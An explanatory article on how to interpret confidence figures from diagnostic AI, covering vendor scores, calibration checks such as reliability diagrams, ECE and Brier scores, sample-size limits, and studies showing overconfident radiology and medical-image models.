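# Confidence figures from diagnostic AI, and the risks of acting on them without a stated rationale

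## What does it mean when a diagnostic AI says it is 97 percent confident?

Diagnostic AI is software that examines medical data, such as an X-ray, lab results or a written case history, and proposes what disease the patient has. Some products do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram, while general chatbots built on large language models will discuss any disease. Both often attach a number or grade to an answer to indicate confidence in it. The term "confidence figure" covers all of these numbers and grades, however the system produced them.

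An emergency doctor might open a chest radiograph and see "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse) next to "97%", with no explanation of why. The doctor will probably take this to mean that the patient has a 97 percent chance of having a pneumothorax. But the number might instead be how often the software is right overall, the share of pneumothorax cases it catches, or a score on a scale the manufacturer devised.

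In real products, a score can fit one of these interpretations but not another. hChestXR, a commercial program from the Turkish company Hevi AI, scores each of eight chest findings from 1 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as positive. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compares the program's results with CT scans of 920 emergency patients at a hospital in Mardin. For a 25-year-old man with shortness of breath, the program flagged a pneumothorax within two minutes, with a score of 91. A physician who read the same image without seeing the score found none, but the CT scan confirmed the pneumothorax. The program's results for pneumothorax and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) across all 920 patients are given below.

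| | Pneumothorax | Pulmonary oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: patients who had it | 65 of 920 (7%) | 100 of 920 (11%) |
| Sensitivity: share of those patients the program flagged | 91% | 58% |
| Specificity: share of the other patients it left unflagged | 99.8% | 96% |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that were right | 99% | 92% |
| Positive predictive value: share of flags that were right | 59 of 61 (97%) | 58 of 93 (62%) |

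A doctor looking at a flag wants a figure like the one in the bottom row. Sensitivity is measured among patients known to have the disease, and the doctor doesn't yet know whether this patient has it. Accuracy is not very informative here, because 855 of the 920 patients had no pneumothorax, so a program that never flagged one would have been right 93 percent of the time.

None of the rows explains the 91, though, and its match with the sensitivity is a coincidence. The positive predictive value of 97 percent for pneumothorax covers every flag with a score of 51 or higher, and the same cut-off gave 62 percent for oedema. Damar and Yaman could not test whether higher scores went with a correspondingly higher share of true findings, because the system did not provide scores of 50 or below.

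Positive predictive value also moves with prevalence, and it can move a very long way:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a South Korean program for mammograms, had a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 82 percent at its default cut-off, according to clearance documents from the US regulator, the FDA (2026). At those rates, 82 percent of its flags would be right in a group where half the women have cancer. In ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same program would be right in 2.6 percent of its flags, or one in 38. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) note in *ESR Essentials* that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50 percent, mainly because this keeps the number of patients manageable.

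### A classifier's output

Most programs that read images are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings a developer has adjusted on thousands of labelled examples. The last step produces a raw number, z, which can be of any size and either sign. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a network's raw output of 0 to 0.5, and a raw output of about 3.5 to 0.97. The result looks like a probability, but the function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, including the output of an untrained network.

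Training gives some reason to read the output as a probability. Developers usually adjust the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which rises steeply when the network gives a high figure to a wrong answer and is lowest, on average, when the outputs match the real frequencies in the training data. Those frequencies may differ from those among real patients, because many diseases are rare and developers often balance the data so that it includes enough sick patients. Lunit, for instance, advertises that more than 30 percent of the cases used to train its mammography software were cancers.

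*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on original clinical data with models trained on data altered to contain equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. The study used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. The models trained on altered data ranked patients by risk about as well as the others, or very slightly worse, but their predicted risks no longer matched what happened to the patients.

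The distortion can be large. If half the patients in the training set are ill, the odds of illness before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 1, and an output of 0.97 raises them to about 32 to 1. In a screening population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the starting odds are about 1 to 166, so the same evidence gives odds of 32 to 166, a probability of 16 percent. This assumes that sick women look the same in both groups, and that healthy women do too. A developer can correct for the difference in prevalence afterwards, but readers can't tell from a bare "97%" whether anyone did.

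### A vendor's score

Diagnostic programs usually process the network's output further before displaying it. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how Lunit's chest X-ray program did this at the time. The network estimated how probable the finding was at each place on a coarse map of the image. The program converted the highest value on the map into an "abnormality score" from 0 to 100, so the score described the most suspicious spot in the picture. Lunit had used its own validation images to set the cut-off at 15, above which an X-ray was flagged. Among 5,485 heavy smokers and former smokers in an American screening trial, the program flagged 36 of the 48 cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year, but only 3.8 percent of the people flagged had cancer. That percentage was low partly because the network had learned to find nodules, which may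 be harmless.

The choice of cut-off matters as much as the score. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of Lunit's software, which scores ten abnormalities, on 1,670 Dutch radiographs. They subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 to get a "normality" score. Of the images classified as normal, 59 percent were actually normal with Lunit's default cut-off and 81 percent with a stricter one.

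MammoScreen, another mammography program, grades each examination from 1 to 10, and its maker explains that the more extreme the score, the greater the software's confidence. Scores of 7 to 10 appear in red, for high suspicion. MammoScreen (2025) published results from 99,190 examinations, with a prevalence of 6 cancers per 1,000. Cancer was present in 1 in 1,520 women with a score of 1 to 4, 1 in 100 with a 5 or 6, and 1 in 9 with a 7 or more. Even among the top-scoring 1 percent of cases in an in-house benchmark, the rate was 1 in 3. The program is useful, since the red group made up 3 percent of the examinations but included 57 percent of all the cancers. But a score of 9 out of 10 means nowhere near a 90 percent chance of cancer.

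Hologic's Genius AI Detection software scores mammograms from 0 to 100. In a Hologic paper, *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD*, Kshirsagar and Smith (2024) warn that "neither the Lesion Score nor the Case Score represents a probability of malignancy". A score close to 100 means the area looks more suspicious than most of the proven cancers in a reference database. They estimate that in a typical American screening population, about 1 in 27 women with a score of 76 to 100 has cancer.

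Other scores are described in several ways. The FDA document describes Lunit's mammography score as reflecting "the likelihood of the presence of malignancy", while Lunit's own leaflet calls it the AI's confidence level and adds that it does not indicate severity. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* goes further and calls it a malignancy probability score, and *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* treats the company's chest X-ray score as the probability that the image contains one of the findings. Screening results make it hard to read high scores in general as literal probabilities of cancer. In a Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) applied Lunit's program and a Norwegian research model to about 130,000 mammograms.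 They found that slightly under 90 percent of the mammograms in the top 5 percent of scores did not represent cancer.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes two scores from one product, ProFound AI, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The case score represents the software's confidence that cancer is present now, relative to its training database. The risk score represents the chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. A score of 1.6 counts as high on the risk scale but is very low on the case scale.

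### A figure written by a language model

A chatbot generates text piece by piece, with no final output for "pneumothorax" that a sigmoid could convert into a probability. It does compute a probability for each possible next piece, but those probabilities concern wording, and most commercial systems do not disclose them. People therefore ask the model how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt in full. The prompt contains a question and the model's earlier answer, and instructs the model to choose one of ten grades, from "No chance" (0 to 10 percent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 percent), without any reasoning or explanation. A confidence figure that the model writes as text in this way is called verbalised confidence.

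There is decent evidence that such a figure reflects some assessment of the answer and is not made up on the spot. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside several models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a signal that forms as the answer ends, before any request for a rating, and that the model uses later when it writes the rating down. When they transplanted this internal state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also held information beyond the probabilities of the answer's own words.

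It is much weaker evidence that the figure is right. Gemma gave correct answers higher confidence ratings than wrong ones only about 71 percent of the time, on questions about general knowledge and mathematics rather than patients. Smaller models do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were correct, even though they contained useful internal signals. A figure of "97 percent" from such a model carries almost no information, because the model would have given much the same figure for a wrong diagnosis.

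### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against outcomes. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program that looks for lymphoma in dogs. If the program outputs 0.8, a vet cannot take this as an 80 percent chance of lymphoma unless the developers have checked its outputs against which dogs actually had the disease.

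A diagnostic AI is calibrated when its confidence figures match how often it is right. Of every 100 answers that a calibrated system gives at 97 percent confidence, 97 are right and three are wrong. This rate describes a group of patients, and the wrong answers carry the same 97 percent figure as the right ones. The match may also not hold for patients unlike those on whom the system was checked.

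Discrimination is how well a system ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A system can have either property without the other. If 10 patients in 100 are ill and a program gives each of them 60 percent and everyone else 55 percent, its ranking is perfect but all its figures are wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the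 AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the women would not change. But a woman at 97 percent would now show as 0.97 percent, far below the 10 percent at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

A program that ranks patients well can still be wrong when it reports 97 percent confidence. Another program's percentages may be accurate but tell a doctor nothing new about a patient. For example, a program that gave every one of the 920 patients in Mardin a 7 percent chance of pneumothorax would be calibrated for that group, because 7 percent of them had one, but it could not help a doctor decide whom to treat first.

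### Error rates next to the score

In *Is a score enough?*, a commentary on AI scores in radiology, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) give six reasons why nobody can interpret such a score without context. They then propose that hospitals display what a given score has meant in past cases.

One reason is that scales differ between vendors, so a radiologist may see several in a day, or several for one patient. Another is that a scale can change meaning within a single product, so that a case scored 3 last year would score 2 after an update. Updates of this kind are routine. For example, the main change in the version of Lunit INSIGHT MMG that the FDA cleared in April 2026 was a new AI model.

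Two more reasons concern the radiologists who read the scores. One may think a score of 2 justifies a biopsy while a colleague waits for a 3, and the same radiologist's sense of what a 3 means will change with experience. Radiologists also usually don't know the distribution of scores, which may differ between the training data and the local patients. The last reason is how the scores are displayed. Red and green do not mean the same thing everywhere, and about 8 percent of men of European descent cannot easily tell them apart. The display problem seems the easiest to fix. The unknown distribution is the most serious, since it would remain even if every vendor adopted one scale and every radiologist agreed on how to use it.

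The proposed remedy is to show two error rates with each score, treating that score as a cut-off. The false discovery rate is the share of examinations at or above the score that are free of the disease, which is 1 minus the positive predictive value. The false omission rate is the share of examinations below the score in which the disease is present. A hospital would calculate both by running the software on its own past cases. Bernstein and colleagues advise against using the vendor's sensitivity and specificity for this, even after adjusting for local prevalence, because the hospital's patients may differ from the vendor's in other ways.

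One example is a breast cancer program that gives scores from 0 to 1. Of the cases it scores at 0.2 or higher, 98 percent are not cancer (the false discovery rate). Of those it scores below 0.2, 0.24 percent are cancer (the false omission rate). The score is still informative, because cancer is about eight times as common at or above 0.2 as below it. A radiologist who knows both rates can judge how much weight to give a score of 0.2, which the score alone does not show.

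The rate for a cut-off such as "0.2 or higher" includes women who scored 0.9, so a woman who scored exactly 0.2 will normally have a lower chance of cancer than the 2 percent displayed. Hologic, for example, estimates the chance at about 1 in 27 for the whole group scoring 76 to 100, but 1 in 35 for a score of 80. A hospital also needs many past cases to calculate these rates. At 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, a set of 10,000 contains about 60 cancers, which leaves few for each score on a long scale.

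Bernstein and colleagues present the proposal as an untested hypothesis. They expect that radiologists who see the error rates will agree with each other more and raise fewer false alarms, and they outline an experiment to test this. Radiologists would read the same images twice, perhaps 30 days apart, once with the score alone and once with the score and its two error rates.

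## How can a confidence figure be checked?

A hospital or researcher can check a confidence figure by comparing it with the patients' actual diagnoses. This requires past cases that the developers did not use for training, each with the system's answer, its confidence figure and the correct diagnosis. A single case shows almost nothing about whether the figure is accurate, so the checker has to group cases with similar figures and count how many of the answers were right.

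### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram is the usual way to display such a count. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins and sorts the cases into them by confidence. For each bin, it plots the share of answers that were right against the average confidence figure. If the system is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

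Suppose a system answers 100 cases. It gives 60 answers with 97 percent confidence, and 51 of those (85 percent) are right. It gives the other 40 with 70 percent confidence, and 28 (70 percent) are right. The diagram has one point 12 percentage points below the diagonal and one on it. It does not show that most of the cases belong to the point below the diagonal, so Guo and colleagues put a histogram of the confidence figures next to theirs.

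Medical researchers more often plot the stated probability of disease. A 3 percent chance of pneumothorax then appears at 3 percent, whereas a plot of confidence in the answer would show it as 97 percent confidence that there is no pneumothorax. Van Calster and colleagues describe drawing the medical version either by dividing patients into groups of equal size, typically five or ten groups, or by fitting a smooth curve to the individual patients. They regard this plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool for assessing calibration, because a summary number does not show when a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others.

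### Expected calibration error

Researchers who compare many systems still want a single number, and the most common one is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the 100 cases above:

ECE = 0.60 × |0.85 − 0.97| + 0.40 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.072

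The system's confidence is off by 7.2 percentage points on average. The 12-point gap in the 97 percent bin matters more to a doctor looking at a "97%". The average is lower because the system's confidence is accurate in the 70 percent bin. Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.12 here.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the checker draws the bins. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 92 percent confidence, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 98 percent, of which 46 are right. In a single bin from 90 to 100 percent, the average confidence is 95 percent and 95 of the 100 answers are right, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 95 percent gives an ECE of 0.06. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of such opposite errors within a bin.

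Narrower bins would expose these errors, but each would hold fewer cases, so chance would affect its result more. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem for rare conditions. Chance also raises the ECE, because a gap in either direction counts as an error. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the usual estimate is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports that the estimate falls as the number of test cases grows, so an ECE from 200 patients is not comparable with one from 20,000.

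The number of bins sometimes matters little. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that going from 20 to 50 bins changed ECE only slightly for most methods and left their ranking the same. But segmentation programs classify every pixel of an image, so they make far more predictions than a hospital has patients. Results may not be as stable across bin counts in a study of a few hundred people.

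ECE measures only calibration, so a program that ranks cases better can have a worse ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a simple example with two kinds of case, one always positive and one always negative. A program that gives both 50 percent has an ECE of 0. If it gave the negative cases 49 percent and the positive ones 51 percent, its ranking would be perfect, but its ECE would rise to 0.49 with a separate bin for each figure. A developer could also lower ECE while making the ranking worse. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the trick of setting every confidence figure to the system's overall accuracy. In the example of 100 cases, putting "79%" on every answer would lower the ECE from 0.072 to 0.

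ECE also looks small for rare diseases, because the gaps between predicted and observed risk cannot be large when both are tiny. In a screening population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a program that gave every woman a risk of 0.06 percent would understate the average risk by a factor of ten, but its ECE would be only 0.0054.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the answer was right (or the disease present) and 0 if not:

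Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A wrong answer given at 97 percent confidence adds 0.94 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.0009. The table shows both measures for the same 100 answers with three different sets of confidence figures.

| Figures shown to the doctor | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | 0.072 | 0.1691 |
| 79% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.1659 |
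| 85% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | 0 | 0.1605 |

The bottom row is the most useful to a doctor. It has the best Brier score, but its ECE is the same as that of the row above. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

Lane explains that the score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty. For the top row, this is 0.0086 − 0.0054 + 0.1659. Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in how often the answers are right. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, and is the score a system would get by always giving the overall rate.

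The uncertainty term makes the raw score hard to interpret. In the screening population, a program that gave every woman a 0.6 percent risk would score 0.006, which looks excellent even though the program does not distinguish one woman from another. Van Calster and colleagues therefore describe a scaled version, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score of such a constant forecast. A perfect model gets 1 and a constant forecast gets 0. The system in the top row gets −0.02, which means its overconfidence worsened its score slightly more than its ranking improved it.

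ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* reports both for models tested on hospital patients with schizophrenia. A simple regression model had a better ECE than the hierarchical model (0.099 against 0.118) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.191 against 0.141). The confidence intervals for ECE were wide and overlapped, so the regression model's advantage on ECE may be noise.

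### Calibration intercept and slope

Neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether a model's figures are too high or too low. Medical statisticians use two other numbers for this, both from a regression on the logarithm of the odds:

log(actual odds of disease) = a + b × log(odds stated by the model)

The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and ideally it is 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one means that it underestimates risk. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the intercept was 0.81 in the 894 women. The actual odds were therefore about 2.2 times the stated odds, so a stated risk of 10 percent would correspond to about 20 percent. A simpler measure also showed underestimation, with 23 percent more malignant tumours than the sum of the model's probabilities.

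The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression estimates both numbers freely. Ideally it is 1. If it is below 1, the high stated risks are too high and the low ones are too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its stated risks was about right even though their level was not.

The intercept and slope can both be wrong in the same model. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that other researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.63, a stated 97 percent would correspond to an actual risk of about 90 percent, and a stated 3 percent to about 10 percent.

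### Levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues arrange these checks in four levels, from being right on average to being right within every group.

| Level | What must be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated risk equals the share of patients with the disease | Calibration intercept, or observed cases divided by expected cases |
| Weak | In addition, the risks are on the whole neither too extreme nor too moderate | Intercept and slope |
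| Moderate | Of the patients given any particular figure, that share has the disease | Calibration plot |
| Strong | The figure is right for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses | Only partly possible, with plots for subgroups |

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies those above it in the table. However, passing a less strict level guarantees little about a stricter one. If half the patients are ill, a program that gave every ill patient 10 percent and every healthy one 90 percent would have perfect mean calibration. Similarly, an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal.

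A system that is calibrated in the ordinary sense has moderate calibration. A patient might reasonably hope for strong calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues call "utopic".

### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a hospital finds 30 past cases in which its system reported 97 percent confidence, and one of the answers was wrong. The error rate is 3.3 percent, close to the expected 3 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent. The system might be right only 83 percent of the time when it reports 97 percent. Six errors in 200 cases would narrow the range to about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, and 30 errors in 1,000 would narrow it to about 2.1 to 4.3 percent. Only cases with a figure near 97 percent count towards these totals, so the whole test set usually has to be much larger.

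A small study can be badly misleading about a model's calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, took a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, and simulated outcomes as if its predictions were perfectly calibrated. They then drew 100 samples of 100 patients and plotted a calibration curve for each. At a predicted risk of 90 percent, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60 to 100 percent. A researcher with only one of those samples could have wrongly reported that the model was seriously overconfident.

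A common rule of thumb is to use at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve. In breast screening, finding 200 cancers takes about 33,000 mammograms. Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point at best, because the number needed also depends on how the model's predictions are distributed. For the covid-19 model, they calculated a minimum of 949 patients, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. With that many patients, the simulated curves still varied by 5 to 15 percentage points in most places. A sample of this size is large enough to show that a stated 97% is really 70%, but probably not that it is really 92%.

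### Groups hidden in the average

Even a check with enough cases can miss a group of patients for whom the confidence figure is wrong. If a system reports 97 percent confidence in each of 100 cases and makes three errors, its overall accuracy matches the figure exactly. But two of those errors could be among the 10 patients who have had lung surgery, in which case the system was right for 80 percent of them and about 99 percent of the other 90.

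Ten patients are too few to estimate the group's error rate, though. Two errors in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent, so the hospital would have to collect more cases from that group. Dividing the patients further would leave even fewer cases in each group.

Multicalibration means calibration within many overlapping groups at once. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) applies the idea to chest X-ray models and 14 groups defined by sex, race or both. For one simple model, the worst-case calibration violation could be as large as about 0.42. This is an upper bound, calculated with estimates of each patient's group instead of the true records, so the actual violation may be smaller.

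Methods that guarantee calibration across subgroups typically need tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases, according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection. The paper recommends a test that looks for miscalibration among all the subgroups in a dataset and needs fewer cases.

### Which group's rate is the patient's own?

If the next patient has had lung surgery, the chance that the answer is right could be given as 97 percent or 80 percent, because the patient belongs to both groups that these rates describe. The patient may also be a woman, a smoker and under 40, and each of those groups has its own rate, as does each combination of them. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use the reference-class problem.

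Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that a group defined by everything known about a person contains too few other people to supply a rate. Somebody has to decide which characteristics to leave out, and different choices generally give different probabilities. Stern (2010) likewise argued in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid medical methods using different risk factors can assign very different risks to one patient, and that none of those risks is the true one.

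In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how far such estimates can diverge. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in statistical method, how they handled measurements and missing data, which of three hospitals the training data represented, and the random sample of patients used. Each had 10,000 training cases, most of them necessarily synthetic.

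The models ranked patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But the middle 95 percent of their estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for the most extreme patient. When only the random sample varied, the average span was 4 points. At the usual 10 percent threshold for more extensive surgery, an average of 11 percent of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

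Some of that spread comes from applying models based on patients in Rome or Malmö to patients in Leuven, and a hospital could reduce it by using models based on local data. The rest is harder to remove, because reasonable statisticians make different modelling choices. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that "truly individual risks do not exist". They still defend using such models, since a decision rule can benefit patients as a whole even if each patient's estimate is unreliable.

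Roth and colleagues are more optimistic about settling disagreements. If two models differ substantially for many patients, those patients include a large group for whom the models predict different average outcomes. Counting the actual outcomes in that group proves at least one model wrong. Its owner corrects it, which makes it more accurate, and the comparison is repeated until the models agree about almost everyone. The process guarantees this agreement, but both models could still be wrong. They may also still differ on a few patients, whose cases Roth and colleagues suggest sending to a panel of experts. The method requires two models and a shared set of outcomes, which a doctor with one commercial program does not have.

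*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) is more dismissive, saying that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". It treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, and says users can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. This is sound practical advice, but users still have to decide which sets those should be. For the lung surgery patient, a check on similar patients is more relevant than the overall 97 percent, provided there are enough of them.

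### When the right answer is uncertain

All these checks treat the recorded diagnosis, or reference standard, as correct. If it is wrong in 3 cases out of 100, a system that never makes a mistake will appear right 97 percent of the time, and a system that has learned the same mistakes from its training data will appear perfect. When confidence is high, errors in the records can be as common as the errors the checker is trying to measure.

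Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* how much a result can depend on the reference standard. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. They scored the answers against the labels in a public database, and also against the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel placed 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful grade that counts as neither healthy nor diseased, and moved another five from healthy to diseased.

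The students accepted wrong advice from the AI in 15.6 percent of cases when the advice was judged by the database labels, and in 7.8 percent when it was judged by the panel's standard. Leaving out the 23 doubtful images reduced this measure of over-reliance to 11.4 percent, and changing the diagnoses for the five others accounted for the rest of the fall. The AI's measured accuracy also rose, from 70 percent on all 50 images to 78 percent on the remaining 27.

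The panel's standard is not necessarily better. Before discussing the images, its members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). Baltay and colleagues do not claim to know which set of labels is closer to the truth. Early osteoarthritis is an especially unclear diagnosis. Some other diagnoses can be checked against a firmer reference, such as the CT scans that confirmed or ruled out a pneumothorax in the Mardin study.

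## How trustworthy are the confidence figures of current systems?

Guo and colleagues, whose reliability diagrams appear above, found in 2017 that neural networks had become more overconfident even as they became more accurate. They compared a small network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same photographs. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

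Training helps to explain this overconfidence. Once a large network has learned to classify almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy penalty by moving its outputs closer to 0 or 1. It makes more mistakes on new cases, so these extreme outputs are too confident. Large language models have since added verbalised confidence, and most recent medical tests concern these models.

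### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India runs Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark of difficult radiology cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) explains that the lab keeps the first version's 50 cases private so that developers cannot train on them. This version measured only accuracy. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 83 percent for radiologists, 45 percent for trainees and 30 percent for GPT-5, the best model in September 2025. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent through its web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs with more computation.

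The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, also tests confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know." A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

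The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it answered "I don't know" in half of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would still have 120 right answers, but its score would double to 800.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap was smaller on accuracy alone, where the top model, Gemini 3 Pro, almost matched the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. This was especially true of models trained for medical use and of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually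 with medium or high confidence.

RadLE's main index rewards caution, but it is not a strict measure of calibration. At high confidence, a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, so a model that reports full confidence in an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right still gains points on average. A good score therefore does not show that a model is right 97 times in 100 when it reports 97 percent. The cases are also difficult, so the error rates do not carry over to routine work.

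### Questions about medical images

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, examined calibration more directly by asking eight open-weight models questions about radiology images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains an abnormality. The models came from three families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT) and had 2 to 38 billion parameters. For their main results, the researchers generated 20 answers to each question and used the level of agreement among them as the confidence figure.

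Every model was overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 43 to 65 percent and average confidence from 64 to 95 percent. The most accurate model, the largest Qwen3-VL, was right 65 percent of the time with an average confidence of 95 percent. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. In 15 comparisons of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the larger model had a lower calibration error in eight and a higher one in seven.

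Many of these questions concern the type of scan or the part of the body, so the study is only indirect evidence about diagnosis. The gap was wider when the models wrote their own answers than when they chose from fixed options such as yes and no, and a doctor asking a chatbot for a diagnosis normally wants an open-ended answer.

Medical training does not reliably improve calibration. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four small models 1,179 questions with fixed options and requested a confidence figure each time. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44, against 0.28 for Molmo, a general one. Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may damage calibration, but another medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE of the four (0.26). The models' confidence figures also distinguished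 right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56.

Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of unreliable confidence figures in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*. They showed three general models 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4 percent of the images, although it classified only 55 percent of the children correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

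GPT-4o mostly gave high figures when it answered "yes" and low figures when it answered "no", as if the figures were the chance of a fracture rather than its confidence in the answer. Its answers were right half the time, so the figures would not have helped a doctor under either interpretation.

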